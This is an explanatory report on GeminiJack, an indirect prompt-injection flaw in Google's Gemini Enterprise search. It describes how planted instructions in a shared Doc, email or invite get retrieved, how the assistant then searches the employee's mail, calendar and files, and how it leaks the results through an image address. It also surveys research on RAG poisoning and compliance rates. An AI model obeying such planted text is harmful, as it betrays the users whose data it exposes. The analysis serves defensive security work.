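# GeminiJack: data theft through poisoned shared documents in Gemini Enterprise search

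## The disclosure and the ideas needed to follow it

GeminiJack is a security flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the AI assistant and search product that Google sells to companies. Researchers at Noma Security, an Israeli firm, found it in the first half of 2025 and reported it to Google, which changed the product before Noma published its findings on 8 December. The name also refers to the attack that the flaw made possible, in which an outsider could collect a company's emails, calendar entries and documents without stealing a password or planting malware.

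Someone outside a company shares a Google Doc about budgets with a person inside it. The Doc contains instructions meant for the AI. Later, an employee who has never opened the Doc types "show me our budgets" into Gemini Enterprise. The system fetches the Doc along with the company's real budget files. The model follows the planted instructions as well as the employee's request, and searches mail, calendars and documents for sensitive material. It puts what it finds into the web address of an image and includes that image in its answer. While the employee reads the budget figures, their browser tries to load the image from the attacker's server, and this request sends the data to the attacker.

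The budget example comes from Noma, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes it. The attacker could have used an email or a calendar invite just as effectively as a Doc. A poisoned document is any such item with instructions for the AI planted in it.

### The products and their names

Gemini Enterprise lets an employee ask one question across all the sources the company has connected, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and get a written answer. An attacker could reach only the data in those sources that the employee has permission to see. Companies can also use Gemini Enterprise to build and run agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks.

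When Noma found the flaw, Google was selling the product as Agentspace. *Check out the latest features from Google Agentspace at Google Cloud Next* (Pai, 2025) advertised its "unified enterprise search", which employees could reach from the search box in Chrome. On 9 October 2025, Google noted on that post that Agentspace was now part of Gemini Enterprise. The launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025), has the same date. The December press accounts use the new name throughout, even for events of the previous spring and summer.

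Vertex AI Search, the other affected product, is a Google Cloud service for developers who want to build a search engine over a website or a company's own data. It shared underlying technology with Gemini Enterprise at the time. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes it as the search feature built into Gemini Enterprise. According to *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025), Noma's report placed the flaw "inside Google Gemini Enterprise and previously in Vertex AI Search". "Previously" could mean that the researchers first found the flaw in Vertex AI Search, or only that Google had since separated the two products.

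Google has also renamed Vertex AI Search. Its current product page, *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, describes Agent Search as "formerly Vertex AI Search". THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported the wider rebranding, in which Vertex AI, Google's set of tools for building with AI models, became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. "Gemini Enterprise" now appears in the names of both the employees' assistant and the developers' toolkit, so anyone comparing Google's current documentation with the 2025 reports has to keep the two apart.

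### How an outsider's text comes before the model

A language model's training data does not include a company's private files, so the model needs the relevant passages when a user asks about them. The usual way to supply them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google Cloud defines as an architecture that joins a language model to a data retrieval system, "or in other words, a search engine".

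The system can prepare documents for search before anyone asks a question. It splits them into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and stores the results in an index. When an employee types a question, the search engine looks for the passages that fit it best. The system then gives the model those passages and the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

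The text the model reads at that point is its context window. It contains the employee's question and the retrieved passages, whoever wrote them. A passage can end up there even if nobody at the company has opened the document it came from. It only has to look relevant to the question, which is why the attacker in the example writes about budgets.

Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that override what it should be doing. In the direct form, the attacker types them into the chat. In the indirect form, as SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say* defines it, the attacker puts them into a data source the model relies on for its answers, such as a document or an email. This takes little effort. Tenable's *Why Google's Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks* points out that anyone outside an organisation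 can send it an email, an invite or a file.

The indirect form matters more for theft because it can exploit another person's access. A person who types hostile instructions into an assistant can normally reach only the data available to their own account. When the instructions arrive in a retrieved document, the model works with the access of the unsuspecting employee who is using the assistant. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, said in an interview for CTech's *Noma* that "the attacker does not necessarily need your credentials."

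Similar attacks were already known by December 2025. The security firm HiddenLayer had used instructions hidden in emails and documents to make Gemini show users phishing links. Its target was Gemini for Workspace, the version of the assistant that works inside Gmail, Slides and Drive. Other researchers had found related weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Slack's assistant. Noma targeted a search tool that companies connect to many of their data sources at once, and the attack also had a way to send the results out.

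### Why "zero-click" fits, more or less

Noma calls GeminiJack a zero-click attack, and most headlines repeated the term. Taken literally, the term looks wrong, since nothing happens until an employee runs a search. SecurityWeek even wrote that the method "did not require any user interaction". TechNadu was more careful in *New AI-Native Threat*, writing that the attack needed no interaction "beyond a normal search".

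The term means that the victim does not interact with the attacker's material. The employee does not click a link in the poisoned document, open it, or need to know that it exists. The last step needs no click either, because browsers load images automatically. Most advice to staff about phishing concerns deciding whether to trust something a stranger has sent, but the employee never faces that decision here. They are using a tool their employer gave them for a task they may do many times a day.

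The attacker cannot choose when the attack goes off, or be sure that it ever will, because somebody first has to ask about a subject close enough to the planted text for the system to retrieve it. Levi compares the attack to a mine that any employee searching across documents is likely to trip, according to Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025). This comparison describes the attack better than the label does, since a mine also goes off only when someone triggers it.

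### From report to publication

Sources disagree about when Noma told Google about GeminiJack. TechNadu gives 6 May 2025, and SecurityWeek, citing Noma, also gives May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* gives June, as do SC Media and *Gemini Enterprise*, the product's entry in the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of AI agents.

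The sources probably disagree on the date because it was written in figures. Paganini, whose article follows Noma's report closely, writes that the researchers found the flaw "on 05/06/25" and reported it the same day. In the American order that is 6 May, the date TechNadu gives. With the day first, as Israelis and most Europeans write dates, it is 5 June. Noma is an Israeli company, so 5 June is more likely, but a firm publishing in English for an international market may well use the American order, and SecurityWeek attributes its May date to Noma. The earlier date would make the period of exposure about a month longer.

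The sources agree more closely on the later dates. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google confirmed receipt of the report in August and began working with Noma on a fix. SC Media writes that the two had resolved the problem by November, which is consistent with SecurityWeek's statement in December that Google had rolled out the mitigations "in recent weeks". Noma published on 8 December, and most of the press coverage followed within three days.

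If the June date is right, Google took about two months to confirm that it had the report and about five to put the fix in place. Paganini's remark that Google "quickly addressed the issue" seems inconsistent with that timeline. Google relaunched the product as Gemini Enterprise on 9 October, during this period, so it probably went on sale under the new name before the repair was finished. Some coverage instead understated Google's progress. *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025) described Google as "scrambling to contain" the flaw on 11 December, weeks after the company had dealt with it.

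### Whose word the account rests on

Almost everything public about GeminiJack comes from Noma. The news articles retell its report or quote Levi, so their agreement adds little evidence. Noma also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for securing AI systems, including tools that test and monitor AI agents. Levi told Security Boulevard that the only way to stop such attacks is an added layer of security that analyses prompts, which is the sort of product his employer offers. That is a reason to read the firm's advice and larger claims with some care, but it casts little doubt on the finding itself, which Google has accepted.

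Noma's report included a step-by-step demonstration of the attack, and a video showed information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search. Levi told TechNadu that the team had extracted "lengthy emails" but had not verified the maximum amount that one request could carry. Some coverage warns of larger thefts. Paganini, for instance, writes that a single injection could take years of emails, a full calendar and entire document repositories. The search may have been able to read that much, but nobody has publicly shown that much going out through an image address in one attack.

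Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description of the findings is accurate and that it has mitigated the vulnerability. Google had every reason to dispute an exaggerated report, so its confirmation is the best corroboration available and establishes that the attack worked broadly as Noma described. The confirmation does not cover every figure and adjective that journalists added afterwards.

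Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) reports that Google documented the fix in an advisory on 9 December. The other coverage does not mention an advisory, and Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of what it changed. Both statements can be true if the advisory was brief, but it seems doubtful that Google published a detailed one.

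Much remains unseen outside Google, including the design of the fix. Outsiders had little information about Gemini Enterprise even before GeminiJack. The AI Agent Index found no internal safety evaluations or third-party tests of the product. It also found no statement of which model the product runs on, and listed it as "presumably Gemini".

### Whether anyone used it

No outlet has named a victim, and neither Noma nor Google has reported a real theft. Ticong writes that "millions of users were affected" but gives no source, and no quoted statement from Noma or Google supports the number. At most, the phrase could describe people whose employers used the product while it had the flaw.

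The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no one was attacked than it would be for most kinds of break-in. According to Noma, the attack set off no traditional security tools and the outgoing data looked like an ordinary image request, so a company that lost documents this way might never have noticed. Google is best placed to look for traces in its own records, but none of the press accounts reports that it did.

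The uncertainty shows in how the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, classifies the case. The monitor collects news stories about AI and labels an event an "incident" if an AI system led to actual harm, or a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so. Its page on this case, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), has the overall label "AI incident". The page lists eleven news articles, each with its own label. Nine are labelled "incident", and the other two, from SC Media and Security Boulevard, are labelled "hazard" because neither reports actual harm.

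All eleven articles describe the same flaw, and the split seems to come from their wording. An AI system generates the monitor's reasoning, and the OECD states that the information does not represent its official views. Where an article says that GeminiJack "allowed" attackers to steal data, the system tends to conclude that attackers stole some. Its explanation for the Infosecurity Magazine article combines actual and possible harm in one phrase, "the harm has occurred or was possible". Its explanation for Paganini's Security Affairs article is that the attack "was realized (not hypothetical)", although the article describes only what the researchers demonstrated. By the monitor's own distinction, GeminiJack is a hazard, because researchers proved the flaw and Google fixed it, with no reported victim. A count of AI incidents that relied on the page's overall label would include a theft for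 which there is no public evidence.

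## What the search could reach and why that widened the exposure

The attack used the access of the employee running the search, so how much an attacker could take depended on which sources the company had connected to Gemini Enterprise and what that employee could open in them.

### One set-up, every later query

An administrator makes a source searchable by creating a data store for it. In July 2025, when the product was still called Agentspace, Google Cloud described the few steps this took for Drive. In the console, the administrator selected Drive from a list of sources, connected either the entire Drive or particular shared drives and folders, and picked a region and a name. They then attached the data store to the search app that employees use.

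Nobody repeats these steps when an employee asks a question. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Noma's researchers as writing that after the set-up the system has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". An employee who asks about budgets may not know which sources the company has connected.

Cyber Security News' *Gemini Zero-Click Vulnerability Let Attackers Access Gmail, Calendar, and Docs* reports that Google configured the data sources to grant persistent access. According to Noma and Google's own instructions, the customer configures them. Google built the connectors, but each company decided whether to connect its mail, calendars and whole Drive. Companies had good reason to connect a lot, since a company-wide search is not much use if it leaves out half the company's data.

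### Copying the data or asking the source

Gemini Enterprise can reach a connected source in two ways, which Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* compared in July 2025. The first is ingestion, which Google also calls indexing. A connector reads the source with credentials an administrator supplied, copies what it finds into the Vertex AI Search index, and updates the copy on a schedule. A full sync replaces the contents of the data store with the current state of the source. An incremental sync, which runs every three hours by default, brings in only new and changed items. When an employee asks a question, the search engine searches this copy.

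The second way is federation, in which Gemini Enterprise sends each question to the source when the employee asks it, instead of copying the data in advance. For Drive, Google Cloud said in February 2026 that Gemini Enterprise sends the query to the Drive API, the interface other programs use to access Drive, then blends the results with those from other sources and displays them. Google warned in 2025 that federation might give poorer search results, while ingestion takes more storage and time.

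For an attacker, the choice between ingestion and federation mostly affects timing. Under ingestion, a poisoned document does nothing until a sync has copied it. If a security team then deleted the original from the source, a working copy could stay in the index until the next full sync, which might be several days away, because incremental syncs do not carry over deletions. Under federation, the document is available only while the source's own search returns it. Both methods put the document's text in the model's context window, so neither protects the model from planted instructions.

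### Whether Gemini Enterprise "indexed" the poisoned file

Google's Drive instructions from July 2025 describe a federated connection in which "data isn't copied into the Vertex AI Search index". By that description, Gemini Enterprise requested the poisoned Doc from Drive during the employee's search. Drive presumably keeps its own, separate index to answer such requests. This contradicts press accounts, which commonly describe the file as something Gemini Enterprise had already taken in. Cyber Security News writes that the product's architecture "indexes Gmail emails, Calendar events, and Docs", and Ticong writes that the hidden phrasing took effect "once the file was ingested".

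Google Cloud's *Create a first-party data store*, a page from the same month, described an alternative called advanced drive indexing, which did copy Drive data into the product. Most customers probably did not use it, because it was in private preview, open only to customers Google had selected, and a company's most senior Workspace administrator had to authorise the connector to read Drive files across the organisation.

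However, the same page listed advanced indexing as a prerequisite for "search summarization" and follow-up questions on Drive data. GeminiJack needed the model to write an answer, so if this requirement held, an attack through a Doc may have needed an indexed Drive. But the federated Drive instructions included an option to exclude the data from generative AI features, which suggests that those features could use federated data without advanced indexing. One of the two pages was probably out of date.

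None of the coverage identifies which kind of Drive connection Noma used in its tests, so it is safer to say that Gemini Enterprise "retrieved" the file than that it "indexed" it. Gemini Enterprise retrieved files with both kinds of connection, but it indexed them only with the preview version, going by Google's documentation of the standard connection.

Google was less explicit about mail and calendars. The July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Connect to Gmail* does not state whether the product copied messages or queried Gmail live. The broader page on first-party sources introduces its Gmail steps with the words "ingest data". But that page also warns administrators to wait before searching Google Groups because ingestion can take hours, and it has no such warning for Gmail. The missing warning makes live querying somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence.

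The title of Google Cloud's *Sync from Google Calendar* suggests that the product copies calendar data, but its instructions include no sync schedule or waiting period. According to Google Cloud's *set up data store* page for Calendar from December 2025, the product sends each query to the Calendar API. A month later, Google Cloud listed the connection mode as "Federated search". Calendar may well have worked this way in the summer too, but Google changed the retrieval systems in between, so the winter pages don't show how the product worked when Noma tested it.

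### A search with the employee's own rights

Even when a company connects a whole Drive, Gemini Enterprise is supposed to return only files that the person searching could already open. Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider* explains that Google uses the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins, to identify the person searching and check their access to each document in the results. Google Cloud's *Set up data source access control*, written for Vertex AI Search, gives the example of a company whose staff search Confluence, a workplace wiki. Each employee gets results only for pages they can open with their own Confluence account.

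In *Agent Builder data store with Google Drive*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who had to connect an entire Drive asked whether anyone searching could reach their personal files. Someone replied that other people could reach only the drives they had in common with the user.

With a federated source, the product can leave much of this checking to the source. The July 2025 pages for Drive, Gmail and Calendar all listed the same error for searches that used a service account (an account belonging to a piece of software), so a search of Workspace data had to run under a person's credentials. Personal Gmail accounts could not search company data stores, so an attacker could not query the company's data directly from outside.

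When a connector ingests a source, it has to copy the permissions along with the content. The August 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* gives an example with two pages, each belonging to a different group with one member. The connector copies the group memberships in one sync and the pages in another, and the system combines them to determine that each person may see one page. The copied permissions can go out of date. Administrators could schedule the membership sync anywhere from every 30 minutes to every seven days, so someone removed from a group might keep their old access in search for a while.

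The filter did not apply to periodic imports that administrators set up from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, or from its Cloud Storage service. Both types of import were in public preview in July 2025. Google warned that the imported data might contain access controls but that "these controls won't be respected". If a company had imported a payroll table this way, anyone who could use the search app might have been able to query it. Noma's published attack concerned Workspace data, so it did not depend on this gap.

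### What the filter limited

The planted instructions ran "with the employee's permissions", as Expert Insights puts it, so a single successful attack could take no more than one employee could read. The years of emails that Paganini writes one injection could take are those in the searching employee's mailbox, and the "entire document repositories" are the ones that employee could open. A finance director's account might contain most of what an attacker wants, while a new recruit's might yield very little.

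This limit applies to each search separately. If a second employee's search retrieves the same document a week later, the attacker also gets material from that person's mailbox and files. Over several months, an attacker could use a widely shared document to collect far more than any one employee could see.

Permission filtering also limited who could trigger the attack. The product would not show a poisoned document to an employee without access to it, so that employee's searches could not bring it into the context window. In SecurityWeek's budget example, "any employee" can trigger the attack, and Levi's comparison to a mine, in Security Boulevard, is equally broad, but both hold only where every employee can open the planted item. SC Media more precisely describes an email or invitation sent to the victim, or a Doc shared with them, and says the victim's own search then triggers the attack.

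An email to one person can normally be retrieved only by searches from that person's account. An email to a mailing list reaches everyone on the list. A Doc can be shared with one person or a large group, and the recipients may share it further. An attacker who wanted many searches to be able to trigger the attack had to send or share the item with many people, which also gave more people a chance to notice it.

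### Whether an outsider's Doc could appear at all

In Noma's best-known example, an outsider shares a Google Doc with someone inside the company. Google's later instructions for Drive make it unclear whether such a Doc would appear in the search. By February 2026, Google was telling administrators to verify that all documents were accessible, either by placing them in a shared drive owned by the domain (the company's own Workspace organisation) or by assigning ownership to a user in the domain. A Doc that an attacker creates in an outside account and only shares meets neither condition. Google Cloud's *Set up a Google Drive data store* still included this instruction in late 2026.

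The July 2025 Drive page has no such line, but the dates do not establish that Google excluded foreign Docs as part of the fix. Between July and February, Google fixed the flaw, relaunched the product under a new name, and revised its documentation. The line could have come from any of this work, or from customers asking why some of their files did not appear. The product may have worked this way all along. Google does not state what happens to a file that fails the condition.

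The evidence that Docs owned by outsiders appeared in search results in 2025 is good but incomplete. In Noma's attack steps, which Paganini reproduces, the attacker creates the item and shares it with someone in the organisation. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. But Levi used a looser phrase, "a shared or externally contributed document", in TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*. That could include a file that a contractor adds to a company-owned shared drive. No published account names the owner of the Doc in Noma's demonstration. Google's confirmation makes it more likely than not that a Doc owned outside the company could appear, at least when Noma ran its tests.

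Even a strict ownership rule for Drive would have closed only one route. It would not have covered calendar invitations or emails from strangers, which arrive in the employee's own mailbox. Contractors and suppliers often have legitimate access to a client's shared drives, and employees paste outside text into their own documents.

### What made the exposure wide

The permission filter limited what the search could reach, but several features of the product worked against it, most importantly that one question could draw on several sources at once. According to SC Media, the model would follow the attacker's instructions across Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other parts of Workspace. The planted item and the stolen material could therefore be in different places. Almost anyone can email a company, so once a search assistant could read both mail and Drive, an attacker could use an email to reach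 contracts in a carefully managed Drive folder. A company that had blocked document sharing from outside would still have been exposed through its mail.

The search could also connect to products outside Google. In July 2025, Google listed connectors for Slack, Salesforce, SharePoint, Jira, ServiceNow and about a dozen other outside services. Noma's published findings concern Workspace, and none of the coverage reports a test of whether planted instructions could pull data from these outside services too. Elad Luz, head of research at Oasis Security, told TechFinitive that companies reviewing their connected sources should remember that these may include external integrations. That seems sensible, since the product was designed to search all of them together.

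Because the search had persistent access to connected data, a poisoned document could sit for months before somebody asked a question that retrieved it. If the company connected its calendars in June, a Doc planted in May could be used to steal calendar entries too, with no further effort from the attacker.

A company's careless sharing could widen the exposure, because the filter enforces permissions as they stand, even mistaken ones. Suppose someone accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company. This may do little harm for years, since hardly anyone knows the file exists or would think to look for it. A search tool removes that protection. Ticong points out that the attacker needed no inside knowledge, because general terms for sensitive subjects were enough to steer the model towards the right files. The attack could therefore expose the spreadsheet even if neither the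 attacker nor the employee running the search knew it existed.

Finally, companies buy such a product so that many people will use it. Google recommends creating a group of every employee who uses the app and giving the group the necessary role. This increases the number of people whose searches might retrieve a widely shared document, though it doesn't give them access to any extra documents.

### How the chances add up

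A small calculation shows how much the number of readers matters. Its figures are invented, since nobody has published data on how often employees' searches would retrieve a planted document. Suppose that each employee who can open the document has a 0.5% chance per week of running a search that retrieves it. The chance that a given employee does not retrieve it is then 99.5%, or 0.995. If *n* employees can open the document, the chance that none of them retrieves it in a week is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore

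1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 0.5% with one targeted person, 4.9% with ten, and about 99.3% with 1,000 (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Waiting longer has the same effect as adding people, because ten people over 52 weeks amount to 520 separate chances.

| People who can open the document | At least one retrieval in a week | At least one retrieval in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 22.9% |
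| 10 | 4.9% | 92.6% |
| 50 | 22.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can reach only one person has less than a one-in-four chance of succeeding over a year. If the document is open to a whole company of 1,000, the attacker can expect about five retrievals a week. The attacker does not choose who retrieves it or what access those people have.

The calculation assumes that everyone counted can open the document. If only 50 of the 1,000 employees can, the weekly figure drops from 99.3% to 22.2%, so a company's sharing settings can matter more than its size. The calculation also assumes that employees search independently, each with the same chance every week. In practice, a finance team looks for budgets far more often than a warehouse team, and everyone may look in the same week before a deadline. When searches bunch into the same weeks, more weeks pass without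 one than the formula predicts. If either everybody or nobody ran such a search in a given week, the chance for 1,000 people would be the same 0.5% as for one. The true figure for a large company probably lies well between these extremes.

After retrieval, the model still had to follow the instructions and the browser had to load the image, so the chance of an actual theft would be lower than any figure in the table.

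### The claim about "millions of users"

Ticong's unsourced statement that "millions of users were affected" can be checked against these conditions. The large number may come from placing the flaw in "Google Workspace AI", as Ticong's headline does, because Workspace is Google's general office suite and has a huge number of users. But GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product. Workspace users were not exposed to this attack if their employer had never bought Gemini Enterprise or had not connected any Workspace data to it.

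The attack could have worked on people whose employers had connected their data. None of the coverage gives their number, but it could have been in the millions.

"Affected" also suggests that something happened to these people. For anything to happen to an employee, an attacker had to plant an item that the employee could open, and the employee then had to run a search that retrieved it. No such case is publicly known outside Noma's own tests.

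## How planted text was retrieved and obeyed

The employee's permissions limited what an attacker could take, but the attacker got nothing unless the search retrieved the poisoned document and the model then followed its instructions. Either step can fail on its own. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of text planted in RAG systems, treats them as two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the planted text among its results. The generation condition is that the model produces what the attacker wants after reading that text.

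In one of their tests, meeting only one condition rarely worked. In a database drawn from Wikipedia, they planted texts that only repeated a question. The search returned these texts almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 3% of the questions because the planted texts contained no answer.

### Guessing what someone will ask

The attacker has to guess what employees will later ask about and plant an item on that subject. In Noma's description of the attack, which Paganini quotes, the attacker plants instructions for the assistant to look for terms such as "budget", "finance" or "acquisition", and the employee searches for "Q4 Budget plans". Budgets are a good guess because almost every company has them and somebody asks about them every quarter. A search that compares meanings can also connect "Q4 Budget plans" with a document about next year's spending,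 even if the two share no words.

Blocking files and invitations from outside would have stopped only some planting, since few companies can refuse all email from strangers.

### Competing with the company's own files

If the search engine works with embeddings, it compares the list of numbers for the question, *q*, with the list for each passage, *d*, usually by a measure called cosine similarity:

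sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which the system treats as closeness in meaning. If the search returns five passages, the planted one only has to score higher than the company's fifth-best genuine passage.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how hard it is to get planted text retrieved. They used 11 public document collections, the largest holding 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they added one planted text and checked whether it came up in the top five results. Texts containing only the attacker's instructions never did. The researchers then added a short string of words, chosen by automated trial and error to raise the similarity score. With about ten extra tokens (words or pieces of words), the planted text came up almost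 every time in most of the collections.

The number of genuine documents that fitted the question mattered much more than the size of the collection, which made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. By this measure, in a company with hundreds of budget files, a poisoned Doc about budgets would be less likely to succeed than one on a subject the company has written little about.

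GeminiJack may not have needed such tuning, even though the plain instructions failed without it. Those instructions had nothing to do with the questions in the test, whereas Noma's poisoned item was about the subject of the employee's search. In other ways the test was easier for the attacker, who knew the question in advance and could try out texts on the embedding model. An outsider attacking Gemini Enterprise would have had to guess the question and probably the model too. A text tuned on one small open model came up only 10% of the time when the search used an OpenAI model. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success much less, by under 10% in most collections.

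Drive probably ran its part of the search itself, as Google's instructions for the federated connection suggest, and it may have ranked files by keywords as well as by meaning. Ranking by keywords alone would have been no safer. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) wrote pages to match 300 test questions and added them to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. A standard keyword formula put the planted page in the top ten in 94% of cases, and a method that compares patterns of word use across documents did so in 85%.

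Most of that team works at Google, and it mainly studied a filter that acts at this point, before the model sees anything. The filter scores each result on how relevant it is, whether it shows signs of search manipulation and how much it resembles an instruction. It withholds results that score too high and moves the next ones up. With the filter on, planted pages reached the top ten in only 14% to 16% of cases, and the filter wrongly withheld about 0.6% of genuine results. It would probably do worse against a real attacker, who would try to adapt the planted pages to get past it, which nobody did in this test. The figures still show that a search system can reject a good deal of planted text with little effect on ordinary users.

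### From search results to a prompt

After the search returns its passages, the system has to give them to the model. A Google Cloud reference architecture for companies building their own applications on Gemini Enterprise shows the usual method, in which the system adds the retrieved data to the original question to make one longer prompt. The built-in assistant that Noma tested may work differently, but Noma describes the same step, writing that Gemini Enterprise pulled the attacker's document into its context.

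An attack can still fail if the system retrieves the wrong part of the document. If the system has split up a long Doc, the model may receive a paragraph about budgets without the instructions that appear several pages later. The system is more likely to retrieve a short email or calendar invite whole.

The system could also have kept outsiders' text away from the model at this stage. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend that an assistant never combine emails from external senders with internal documents and the user's question. They acknowledge that this makes the assistant less useful. Much of what employees want to find in their mail comes from customers and suppliers.

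### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole context window as a single sequence of tokens, then repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the end. Every token in the window can affect the prediction, whether it comes from the employee, the developer's standing instructions or a stranger's Doc. RAG depends on this, as Reddy and Gujral explain. Retrieved text is useful because it changes what the model writes, and planted text changes it in the same way.

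Databases once had a similar weakness, which their developers reliably fixed by letting programs send commands and user data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can put markers around a retrieved document and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else. Training makes the model likely to ignore those instructions but cannot guarantee that it will.

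Noma calls the problem "instruction/content confusion", as quoted by SC Media. In a longer description quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Noma says the attack exploits "the trust boundary" between content that users control and the model's processing of instructions. The product's design included that boundary, since Google meant shared Docs to supply material for answers, but nothing in the model's input could enforce it.

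Models differ a lot in how often they follow planted text, so a better model would avoid some of this confusion. But sometimes the line between instruction and content really is unclear. If an employee asks what they have to do before Friday's budget meeting, the assistant has to find instructions in other people's emails and treat them as relevant, which is close to what the attacker wants. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers that judge an email only by its text caught just 60% to 68% of the attacks that had worked on a model in the main phase of the competition. Many of those attacks read like ordinary work email. The researchers suggest checking whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action it calls for, neither of which is clear from the wording alone.

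Training a model to be helpful can make it more likely to obey planted text. Chang and colleagues tested 11 models with a planted text that told them to answer "Yes" to everything. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than those without that training, and larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

### How often models follow planted text

The highest success rates come from studies that made the model's choice easy. In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues took databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and planted five more for each of 100 questions. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the system gave the attacker's false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

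In the 2024 study, only five texts were planted among millions, but the search returned just five passages per question. In the Natural Questions test, an average of 4.8 of those five were planted, so the model received almost no other text. GeminiJack needed only one poisoned document, which the model received alongside the company's real budget files. The planted texts in the study also contained false statements instead of instructions. The results therefore show that a search can reliably deliver an attacker's text and that a model tends to answer as if that text were true, but GeminiJack also required the model to follow planted instructions.

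The email experiments by Chang and colleagues are closer. They used real messages from the energy company Enron, picked a user with a long history and had an AI model write ten questions the user might ask. They planted one email for each question, and an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the mailbox and acted on what it found. The table gives the results for the email version that best matched the questions.

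| What the planted email asked for | Set-up | Email in top five results | Assistant complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer chosen by the attacker | One agent | 100% | 16% |
| A phishing link sent to all the user's contacts | One agent | 98% | 98% |
| Running a program that steals login keys | One agent | 100% | 2% |
| Running a program that steals login keys | Several agents | 100% | 80% |

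Retrieval rates hardly varied, but compliance ranged from 2% to 98%. GPT-4o resisted instructions that looked plainly harmful and was much more willing to carry out routine office tasks. When several agents were used, the agent that ran the program received it from another agent and never saw the email. The researchers think this is why refusals mostly disappeared. The test used only ten questions, with five repetitions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

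Noma instructed the assistant to search and to include an image in its answer. Both are closer to a search assistant's routine work than to running a suspicious program, which suggests that the assistant may have complied fairly often. This is a guess based on a different model and product.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested many more attacks through a public competition, in which 839 people wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send a message its user had not asked for. The hardest of the competition's four levels closely resembles GeminiJack. The user asks about the "Q2 Budget", the search returns ten emails, and the attacker's email has to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from one of the others.

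Participants made about 371,000 attempts in the main phase. The attacker's email reached the model in 362,000 of them, but two of the levels always included it, so this figure is weak evidence about retrieval. About 180,000 attempts got past the organisers' detectors. In 7,200 of those the assistant used its email tool, and in about 3,000, less than 1% of all attempts, it sent the right content to the right address.

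The detectors account for much of the low figure. They flagged another 21,400 attempts that had made the assistant do exactly what the attacker wanted. Adding these to the 3,000, the model complied fully in about 7% of the cases where it read the email. The figure is also low because it counts every failed draft, and participants could retry as often as they liked, with feedback each time. On the hardest level, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded when only a text classifier protected it, compared with 17% when all the defences ran together.

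Newer models resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed attacks from the competition, GPT-4o complied with 58% of them, and GPT-5, set to reason at length, complied with about 23%. The researchers also had an AI model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones, and GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of those.

At the low end, Zhou and colleagues gave two small open models 104 sets of search results, each with a planted page in the top five and no filter in place. Neither model clearly carried out a planted instruction, though a few cases remained unresolved. The result shows that planted text can reach a model without having any effect. It doesn't suggest that such models are safe in an office assistant, because the test had them judge scientific claims in very short answers, which left them little room to do anything else.

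Noma demonstrated that GeminiJack worked, and Google agreed, but Noma has not published a success rate, the number of attempts it needed, or how often the same poisoned document worked twice. The rates in the published studies are not a reliable substitute, because they depend heavily on the model, the task and the defences in place.

Even if the model rarely followed the planted instructions, that would have been enough against a large company. In the invented example, searches retrieve a document open to 1,000 employees about five times a week. If the model followed the instructions in only 2% of those cases, the attacker could expect one success about every ten weeks without doing anything further.

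### Whether the assistant searched again

According to Noma, the assistant leaked the files that the employee's question had brought up and also searched Gmail, Calendar and Docs for sensitive material. In SecurityWeek's example, an attacker has Gemini collect every document containing "confidential", "legal", "salary" or "API key" (a code that gives software access to a service).

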